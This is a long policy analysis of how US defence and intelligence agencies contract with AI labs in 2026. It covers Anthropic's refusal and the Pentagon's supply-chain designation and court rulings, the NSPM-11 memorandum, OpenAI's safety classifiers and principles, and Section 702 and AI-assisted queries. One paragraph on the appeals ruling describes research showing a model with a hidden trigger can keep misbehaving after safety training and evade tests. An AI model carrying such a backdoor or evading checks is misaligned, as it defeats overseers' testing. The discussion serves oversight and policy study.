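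A chip shortage may explain the concession. The intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos could also run on older ones. The White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, subject to a vote in Congress. If the shortage gave Anthropic its bargaining power, the company may find it harder to get such a clause again once the agencies have the newer chips.

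The bar on Americans' data would also be hard to apply. Nobody can reliably remove every American's message from what the NSA collects under Section 702 before a model processes the rest. Either the clause keeps the model out of much of the agency's main work, or it has exceptions that the press reports leave out. As reported, the clause goes further than Anthropic asked for in February.

There is no public report that the two sides signed the contract. The NSA's use of Anthropic's models does not show that they did, because the agency was already using Mythos in April, before the reported negotiations had finished. In late June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency could no longer use a newer version.

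Most of the government has moved towards the opposite template. The Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026 that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI would join OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified networks. The companies agreed to "any lawful use", according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar clause. Its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would let agencies connect an AI system to their own systems as needed "for any lawful Government purpose".

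### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a security role. It replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the guidance issued under it.

The part that affects labs most requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify a system agency staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The worry is reasonable, because a commander should not discover mid-operation that a supplier, or a hacker who broke into the supplier, has switched off the model.

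OpenAI says it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the filters and checks around the model. It says it can update the stack's classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden requests. If it added a classifier that blocked searches of Americans' location data, the White House memorandum could require OpenAI to get approval from the agency whose search it wanted to block. OpenAI's contract is older than the memorandum, and the contract's published clauses do not settle which would prevail.

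Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. One refusal would probably not count as a pattern, but the memorandum sets no minimum number. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must report these to two White House advisers within 30 days but do not have to tell Congress.

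The memorandum's section on accountability forbids agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, to censor speech, or to embed ideological bias. It also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for civil liberties. In Bovens's terms, this names the actor but not the forum. Existing overseers keep whatever powers they had, but the memorandum creates no new report to Congress or outside reviewer, and under its closing provisions nobody can enforce it in court. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accuses it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

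The framework issued with the 2024 memorandum prohibited specific uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not circulate intelligence analysis based only on a model's output without warning readers. They also could not remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

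Words such as "solely" and "unlawfully" left lawyers some room for interpretation here too. But an official who objected to the protest search could have pointed to a specific ban, whatever the law on bought data allowed. Under NSPM-11, the same official has to show that the search is unlawful or unauthorised.

The list lasted less than two years before a single sentence in the new memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded it. The memorandum called for a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days. The annex could contain strict bans, but outsiders could not hold an agency to them because they could not read them.

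### Who would notice a breach

If the protest search ran on a classified network, in breach of OpenAI's March clause, a colleague, a lawyer or the inspector general at the agency might find out. At OpenAI, only a classifier or an engineer with a security clearance could detect it. OpenAI says that running the model in the cloud, and not on the military's own devices, lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

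A classifier could recognise a request to match phones with homes, but it could not easily determine whether the phones belonged to Americans, whether a court had approved the search or why the analyst wanted it. Whether the request breached the contract would depend partly on those facts. If an engineer asked the agency about them, it might reply that the engineer was not entitled to know.

A lab may see even less when its model runs inside another company's product. Claude reached classified networks through a system made by the defence contractor Palantir. Tillipman writes that in such cases the lab's agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did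 not know.

If the engineer did establish a breach, they could tell the agency and any cleared managers with a need to know, but not the uncleared directors or a journalist. The company could ask the agency to stop, use whatever dispute process it had negotiated, or terminate the contract. OpenAI says it would be entitled to terminate if the government broke the terms. But by the time the company acted, the agency would have the protesters' addresses, and termination might not end the use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude until they had a replacement.

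Blocking the search as it happens would work better, and Tillipman thinks technical controls may achieve what contract terms cannot. But NSPM-11 puts that remedy in doubt, and OpenAI may be reluctant to use it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

### OpenAI's July principles

In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI accepts that it is the wrong body to oversee how governments use AI. It says it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". Under the principles, high-risk systems should let government overseers see how agencies use them, with audit logs where the risk justifies it. An inspector general with such a log could reconstruct the protest search, which a lab's engineer might never see in full. But OpenAI also accepts that its own view of highly sensitive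 work "may appropriately be limited", although in February it had presented its ability to verify its red lines as a main reason to trust the deal.

Some of OpenAI's bans are stronger than the contract's published clauses. The company says it will not support using AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, which would cover the protest search if the agency meant to punish the protesters. Its ban on domestic mass surveillance protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign visitors, but not foreigners abroad.

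The July principles are looser on weapons than OpenAI's February statement, which set a red line against anyone using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The principles oppose the use of force without "appropriate human judgment" but add that this does not require a human decision on every action. They allow work on targeting, with closer review, and do not exclude intelligence or offensive military operations.

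OpenAI plans to apply the principles case by case and compares the resulting decisions to "case law". Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, OpenAI commits only to sharing its precedents within the company, subject to legal and security obligations. It can also revise the principles on its own. They bind an agency only if OpenAI writes them into a contract.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon wants the government, not a private company, to set the limits. Voters can't remove a lab's chief executive as they can a president. Company limits also produce odd results, because whether an analyst can run a search may depend on which lab's model the agency has installed. Khlaaf, a critic of the Pentagon's plans, also finds it worrying that private corporations decide how far to constrain a state's use of force.

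The labs can reply that declining to sell something is not governing, because the government can buy from a competitor or build its own model. A lab also knows better than its customer where the model fails. That supports limits based on reliability, such as keeping a model out of weapons because it misidentifies too many targets. This knowledge gives a lab less authority over what the model is used for, since being good at training models does not qualify anyone to decide whose messages the NSA should read.

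A lab's red line works almost as a veto over public policy if no other lab has the ability the government needs, but it may achieve little if several do. Altman expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

When a contract leaves the limits to the government, officials as well as elected legislators shape them, because officials interpret words such as "deliberate". On some questions, they have little law to follow. *All Lawful Use*, an analysis on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that, as far as its authors know, only Pentagon policy specifically regulates autonomous weapons. A contract that allows "any lawful use" therefore lets the department rewrite its own limits on those weapons.

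Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should decide. If Congress required a court order before an agency could search purchased data for information about Americans, the protest search without one would be illegal, and a contract allowing "any lawful use" would not permit it. The law would apply to every supplier and to models the government built itself, and a president could not rescind it with a memorandum.

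Congress is slow and badly informed about the AI systems agencies use. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* finds that the Pentagon's secrecy often keeps even basic facts about them from legislators and the public. A statute that described today's models too closely would soon be out of date, so a law about what agencies may do with Americans' data would probably last longer than one about AI.

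Legislation is the better answer for surveillance, but contract limits are worth having until it comes, because without them the agency's own lawyers alone decide what is allowed. Labs could make those limits more useful by publishing the exact text and by basing them on data and actions that a reviewer can check instead of on an analyst's intentions.

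## What happens when a lab refuses the government

A lab can insist on a contract limit only if it is prepared to lose the contract. Anthropic was prepared to in early 2026, and the government did much more than cancel the contract. Anthropic sued, which forced the Pentagon to give its reasons in public court filings.

### The talks and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The usage policy for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon's security agency cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept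 the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

From December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees defence research. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

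On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, he would treat Claude as a danger and designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

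Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation on X, accusing the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He added that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

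The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "we are very close here."

More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them. The company estimated that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.

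### The NSA, Mythos and the White House

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations its new model, Mythos, to find weaknesses in their own software. The NSA was soon using it, although its parent, the Defense Department, was telling a court that Anthropic's products endangered national security. The phase-out might explain why older versions of Claude stayed in place, but it does little to explain why the NSA started using a new model.

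The White House helped to keep access open. On 17 April Amodei met Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sources told Axios that the next steps would concern how departments other than the Pentagon used Mythos. Some defence officials still distrusted Anthropic, while others in the administration wanted the fight to end so they could use the company's tools. According to press reports, Wiles later approved the NSA's separate contract terms.

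The White House could also restrict access. In June 2026 the administration imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's models, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta reported on 23 June. Anthropic had not withdrawn the model, although the Pentagon had spent months warning that a supplier might cut off its own customers.

### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. A 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation under this law in a federal district court in California. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days to file there, according to *Anthropic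 Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with the president's and Hegseth's orders. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. That was partly right, because Lin's order did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

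In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving it would have acted the same way without them.

Much of the evidence of motive came from the government's own documents. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under the same limits for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also told the court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract terms,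 a risk that signing on 27 February would not have removed.

Lin also found that the designation broke the 2010 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. Hegseth's letters to the committees contained no such explanation. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead while negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

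The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also ruled that the government should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it. But Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

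### The appeals ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to pause the designation under the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

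The 2018 law is broader than the 2010 one because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon still depends on those choices because it must keep upgrading and cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". In California, the government had not disputed that a deployed model stays fixed, that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin concluded that future versions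 posed no emergency, because the Pentagon decides when to install them.

The majority had a point about testing. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model trained to misbehave when it sees a hidden trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training. A test that never included the trigger might miss the problem. But tests of any lab's model have this limitation, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

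The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. It also found that any failure to give notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth, who refused in June to reconsider.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority on this point, since on 24 February he offered to leave Anthropic alone if it accepted the term. The scale of the punishment fits Lin's account better, because a department worried about Claude inside weapons systems had no need to forbid a contractor from using it in unrelated work. The department may have had both motives. The courts were also reviewing different actions under different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower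 definition.

In dissent, Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean something similar to the deceptive acts listed beside it in the law, such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and becoming a national security threat.

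Suppose the Pentagon installs a rival lab's model and a year later asks the lab to drop its ban on tracking Americans with purchased data. The rival also trains new versions, so under the majority's reading, the secretary could find the same risk on the day the lab refused, even though the lab had announced the limit before the Pentagon signed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings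 that favored the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the full court acts.

### What each side can do to the other

The government can put pressure on a lab in several ways, and some are much easier to challenge than others.

| Government lever | Who can review it | Limits of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Ending or refusing a contract | Courts, if the motive was to punish speech | The government may otherwise choose its suppliers, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to drop companies that repeatedly resist its policies |
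| Designation under the 2010 law | Federal district courts; congressional committees receive notice | The secretary can act first and defend the decision later |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The D.C. Circuit, then the Supreme Court | The designation stays in force during the case unless the court pauses it |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department's own appeals process; Congress | The 2018 export control statute rules out most ordinary court challenges |
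| Investigation | A judge, if the agency has to enforce its demands or brings a case | The company bears the cost of answering long before any ruling |

Export controls and investigations deserve more attention in debates about refusal. An official who wanted to punish a lab without writing another memo like Michael's could delay an export licence or open a consumer protection inquiry. Either step might have a legitimate justification, which would make a retaliatory motive hard to prove. The June restrictions show how quickly limits on a model can also affect the government's own users, but they are not evidence of retaliation.

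A lab's main source of power is a model that the government cannot easily replace. In February, Hegseth could tell Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors". By April, Anthropic's principles were the same, but it was in a stronger bargaining position because it had Mythos. It was limiting access to about 40 organisations, and the government was asking how more of its agencies could use the model.

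Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic at the appeals court, including former military leaders, 149 former judges and Catholic theologians. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government. Anthropic still lost, so the briefs probably helped its reputation more than its case.

### The Qwest precedent

People who warn about government retaliation often cite Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest. In court papers made public in 2007, Nacchio said he had refused a request the NSA made at a February 2001 meeting because he thought it was illegal, and that the agency then denied Qwest contracts the company had expected to win.

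Nacchio made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges. He argued he had sold shares in good faith because he expected secret government work to increase Qwest's revenue. A jury convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007. The trial judge treated the alleged retaliation as irrelevant to the charges, and the government blacked out much of the court papers.

Nobody has proved in public what the NSA asked for at that meeting, or that Qwest lost a contract because Nacchio refused. Agencies reject bidders for many reasons, and Nacchio had a strong interest in his version. But because of secrecy, he could not prove the claim and outsiders could not disprove it. Unlike Yahoo's later court challenge to a surveillance order, Qwest's refusal produced no ruling on whether the request was legal.

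Anthropic could make its case because it was arguing over unclassified contract terms, and because Trump and Hegseth announced its punishment on social media. If an agency had asked for help with a secret programme and quietly bought from another company after being refused, the public record might look much like Qwest's.

### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's case against letting a supplier veto how its product is used is strongest where the military already depends on that product. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but warns of operational uncertainty when a supplier the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses.

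Two episodes supported this worry. Michael said that in December Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions to a red line, but that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to ask for one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under fire would have had to wait for a company's answer. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

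These are good reasons to reject Anthropic's terms. They may also justify removing Claude from contractors' products, since the Pentagon would not get rid of it just by declining to buy it directly. The majority accepted that checking each contractor's use would be slow and uncertain. But these reasons do not justify a ban at agencies that play no part in military operations, or a boycott by companies whose use of Claude is unrelated to the military.

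Anthropic also had less power than the word "veto" suggests. Its limits on defence work existed only in a contract. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or read the risk scores that the version for national security customers recorded.

### Refusal as a safeguard

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the work the company objected to. OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks on the day of Hegseth's deadline, with limits of its own, and other companies later accepted "any lawful use". The refusal did make a private negotiation public. The backlash helped push OpenAI to strengthen its wording on surveillance, and the lawsuits exposed emails and memos that outsiders would otherwise have been unlikely to see.

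The courts gave Anthropic a forum in Bovens's sense, because the Pentagon had to explain itself to judges who could examine its record and impose a consequence. Lin imposed one within weeks. But the Pentagon had to answer only for how it had treated a supplier. Neither court had to decide whether the surveillance Anthropic feared was lawful or find out whether any agency was conducting it, so an American whose data an agency had bought would learn nothing about it from either ruling.

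The next lab to consider refusing will know that a designation can survive in court even if the company acted openly and in good faith. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that companies might become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would remove the main benefit the public got from Anthropic's refusal, which was learning about the dispute.

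Refusal would constrain the government more if several leading labs set the same limit on use, because the Pentagon could not replace them all. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity, while their employers supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks.

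## Data that passes between agencies and labs

Labs hold much private information, because people tell chatbots about their health, their legal problems and their work. An agency can demand those conversations from a lab. Data also moves the other way when an agency enters intercepted messages or purchased records into a lab's model. A lab can contest the demands it receives, but it may never see what an agency enters into the model.

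### How an agency gets a user's conversations

The approval an agency needs depends partly on whether it wants content or non-content data. Content means a user's prompts, the model's answers and any uploaded files. Non-content data means account details, such as a name or email address.

| Route | What it can reach | Who approves it | Does the user find out? | What the company can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
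| Subpoena | Account details | An agency, prosecutor or grand jury, usually without a judge | Usually, unless a law or court order forbids it | Exact counts |
| Search warrant | Conversations and files | A judge, who must find probable cause | Usually, though a judge can delay notice | Exact counts |
| National security letter | Limited account details | A senior FBI official | Rarely, because the FBI usually demands secrecy | Ranges only |
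| Individual FISA order | Conversations and files | A judge of the surveillance court | Rarely, unless the government uses the data in a prosecution | Ranges only |
| Section 702 directive | Conversations and files of a foreigner abroad | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under procedures the surveillance court has approved | Rarely, unless the government uses the data in a prosecution | Ranges only |
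| Emergency disclosure | Whatever the company thinks the emergency requires | The company | The company decides | Exact counts |

Criminal investigators mostly use subpoenas and warrants. Intelligence investigators rely more on national security letters and FISA, and their targets seldom learn enough to object. When they don't, the lab is the only party outside the government that can contest the demand.

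Congress wrote Section 702 with phone calls and email in mind, but the law also reaches stored files. Apple lists photos and device backups among the material a FISA order can require, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The law probably reaches chatbot conversations too. Because only one person takes part in each conversation, collecting a foreigner's chats should yield information about fewer Americans than collecting their email. It would still yield some, because users paste in other people's messages and ask about their colleagues.

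A messaging service such as Signal can encrypt messages so that the company cannot read them, but a chatbot normally has to process readable text on the lab's servers. What a lab can hand over therefore depends mainly on how long it keeps conversations.

OpenAI (2026) tells government agencies that it discloses user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Anthropic has a similar policy and promises to notify users unless it believes the law forbids it.

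Labs can also volunteer information. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, Anthropic's 2026 policy lets it send consumers' conversations to the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order. Business accounts are reportedly exempt. A count of government requests would not include such disclosures.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026 it received 794, about eleven times as many, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Of these, 620 were for non-content data, 146 were for content and 28 were emergency requests. The figures do not show how much of the increase came from having more users and how much from investigators learning to request the data.

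In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 non-content requests and one of ten emergency requests. Over the same period, Anthropic disclosed data in response to two of two content requests and seven of 20 non-content requests. Google reports requests for all its accounts together, so readers cannot separate those about its chatbot, Gemini, from those about Gmail.

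These figures show little about intelligence agencies. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national security demands, covering between 0 and 99 accounts. A 2015 law lets companies publish such numbers only in ranges, and to use a range this narrow, they must combine all types of demand and wait a year. The range rules out large-scale collection from Anthropic itself in 2024, although the company was much smaller then. OpenAI's table has no row for national security demands.

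The counts also exclude data that agencies get elsewhere. Anthropic encourages agencies to approach its business customers directly, and its figures do not include cases where a customer hands over its employees' chats.

The largest reported flow of data is OpenAI's reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, which no agency requests. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 of them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes them to the police. That is about 160 times the number of government requests. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, so the reports are not evidence of secret cooperation, but a count of government requests leaves out this much larger flow.

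### Which companies Section 702 reaches

The government can issue a Section 702 directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". In 2023 the surveillance court ruled that one kind of company did not fit the definition. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told a Senate committee that the kind of company is still classified but is reportedly a data centre for cloud computing.

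In April 2024, Congress widened the definition to include "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, or that could do so. ODNI (2026) lists the exceptions, which include hotels, homes, restaurants and libraries. There is no exception for AI labs or data centres.

No court has publicly ruled on whether a lab fits the definition, but a lab plausibly does, since it offers a service and its servers store users' messages. The older definition also covered companies that store or process data for the public, so it probably already applied to most chatbots.

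The 2024 change may matter more for the data centres where the models run. Labs rent much of their computing power, and an agency could serve a directive on a data centre's operator instead of the lab. The lab would then have no directive to count in its transparency report and no chance to object. Encryption would limit what the operator could hand over if only the lab held the keys. Goitein warns that a business unable to pick out one person's messages might have to give the NSA access to the equipment and rely on the agency to keep only its targets' messages.

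The Justice Department promised to apply the wider definition only to the type of company in the court case. The Record reported that many observers take that type to be cloud data centres. If they are right, the promise does not protect the businesses that labs depend on most. Goitein points out that it also does not bind the current administration.

### The renewal that failed in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress had reached no agreement by 17 April, so it extended the law to the end of the month, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. It later extended the law again, to 12 June. The Republican chairs of the Senate's judiciary and intelligence committees wanted to extend it for another 18 months without changes. Senators Ron Wyden and Dick Durbin wanted stronger protection for Americans and limits on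 the government's purchases of personal data.

In the spring President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed, Sledge reports. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law lapsed the next day.

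The wider definition lapsed with it. But according to the Congressional Research Service, directives the government had already issued still bind the companies that received them, and those companies keep their protection from lawsuits. It is less clear whether the government could now serve a lab with its first directive, although the court approval behind existing directives remains in force until March 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target.

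Supporters have looked for a way to renew the law before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". A bill from Durbin and Senator Mike Lee would require a warrant for searches about Americans and narrow the provider definition. Congress had not settled the question by late November.

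### Buying data instead of demanding it

An agency can avoid all these procedures by buying the data. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. Agency lawyers argue that this ruling limits only what the government can compel, so agencies may still buy data on the open market. Privacy law bars phone and internet companies from giving the government certain customer records without legal process, but it generally does not cover data brokers, who collect information from apps and resell it.

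The agencies write most of the rules for these purchases themselves. Executive Order 12333 requires them to follow procedures approved by the attorney general for handling Americans' information. In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies to document their purchases of sensitive data and add safeguards, but a later director can change that policy. Goitein warns that if Congress tightened only Section 702, agencies could buy some of the same information from brokers.

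### Reading what nobody had time to read

Analysts have never had time to read most of what agencies collect, and this protected many people in practice, though it was never a legal safeguard. In 2011, the last year with a public figure, the government collected more than 250 million internet communications under Section 702. Goitein estimates that it now collects close to a billion a year. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each message, eight hours a day, would read about 720,000 in a working year, so reading a billion in a year would take nearly 1,400 analysts.

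The NSA had sophisticated search tools by 2013. Language models can also interpret slang and allusions and combine thousands of messages into one account, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. These abilities could matter more for data collected under Executive Order 12333, which allows agencies to collect in bulk without choosing a target. Under its SOMALGET programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each recording for 30 days. The FBI has no specific rules for searching data collected under the order for Americans.

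### A question that names nobody

Suppose an NSA analyst has 40,000 messages that the agency collected under Section 702 from the staff of a foreign shipping company. The analyst asks a model who is helping the company evade sanctions. The prompt includes no one's name, but the model answers that a freight broker in Houston, an American citizen whom it names, probably arranged three of the shipments.

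FISA defines a query as the use of one or more "terms" to retrieve stored communications of or concerning US persons. The prompt may well meet that definition, but the stricter rules apply only when a search term identifies an American. NSA's *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained* lists an email address or phone number associated with a US person as examples, and the analyst used neither. On that reading, the prompt was an ordinary query, which only had to be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The analyst would not have to justify the prompt as a search for the broker, and the agency would not count it as one.

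If the analyst then typed the broker's name, that would be a US person query. But the model might run that search itself before answering, and the definition does not specify whether a person must choose the terms. No published official answer covers either case. Just Security notes that Congress has not dealt with AI in Section 702 surveillance and that any analysis by the surveillance court remains classified.

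*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, examines automated tools that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court recently allowed the CIA and NSA to use on Section 702 data. The government blacked out the details, but the note concludes that the tools probably resemble a search engine built on a language model. It argues that their legality should depend on whether a human can observe what they do.

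This argument has some merit, because a machine that scans a million messages without showing them to anyone intrudes less than an analyst who reads a hundred. But in this case the analyst saw the result, and the broker had less protection than if the analyst had searched for her by name.

Restore the Fourth's *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead* calls for new legislation covering each time a model takes in a US person's communications. A strict version of such a law would face the same difficulty as the reported clause barring the NSA from using Anthropic's model on Americans' data, and could keep models out of nearly all Section 702 data.

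A rule based on the model's answer would be easier to follow. If an answer identified an American, the system could record a US person query and require a lawyer's approval before the analyst continued. Agencies already have to identify Americans to mask their names in reports, replacing each name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". A reader who wants the name must make a documented request, but a model that reads several reports together may work out the name without one.

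Without such a rule, the official statistics could become misleading. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center ran 7,845 US person queries in 2024, up from 4,684 in 2022. If analysts asked open questions instead of typing names, the count of queries would fall even if they learned about more Americans. The FBI has already failed to track one kind of search, so nobody knows how many Americans those searches affected.

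### Whether humans can check the results

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that using models would always require a human to "double-, triple-check" compliance with the law, according to Defense One. The agency could do this for some tasks. If a model read a billion messages and flagged one in a thousand, reviewers who spent two minutes on each flagged message would need about 33,000 hours. About 17 people could do that in a year, or about 50 if they checked each flagged message three times. If the model flagged one in a hundred, it would take about 500 people to triple-check the flagged messages in a year.

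Summaries are harder to check. Comparing the answer about the Houston broker with all 40,000 messages would take 111 hours, even at ten seconds per message. The analyst is more likely to read only the few messages the model cites. Those may confirm that the broker arranged the shipments, but they will not show that the model overlooked a message in which she asked whether the cargo was legal. Just Security adds that people tend to trust confident automated answers too much.

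A reviewer can confirm that the answer is accurate without deciding whether the agency should have learned it. If the prompt was not a US person query, the reviewer can find that the analyst complied with every rule. Kosiba's reply therefore depends on rules that cover what models do, and on the agency checking itself.

### Shared models and government prompts

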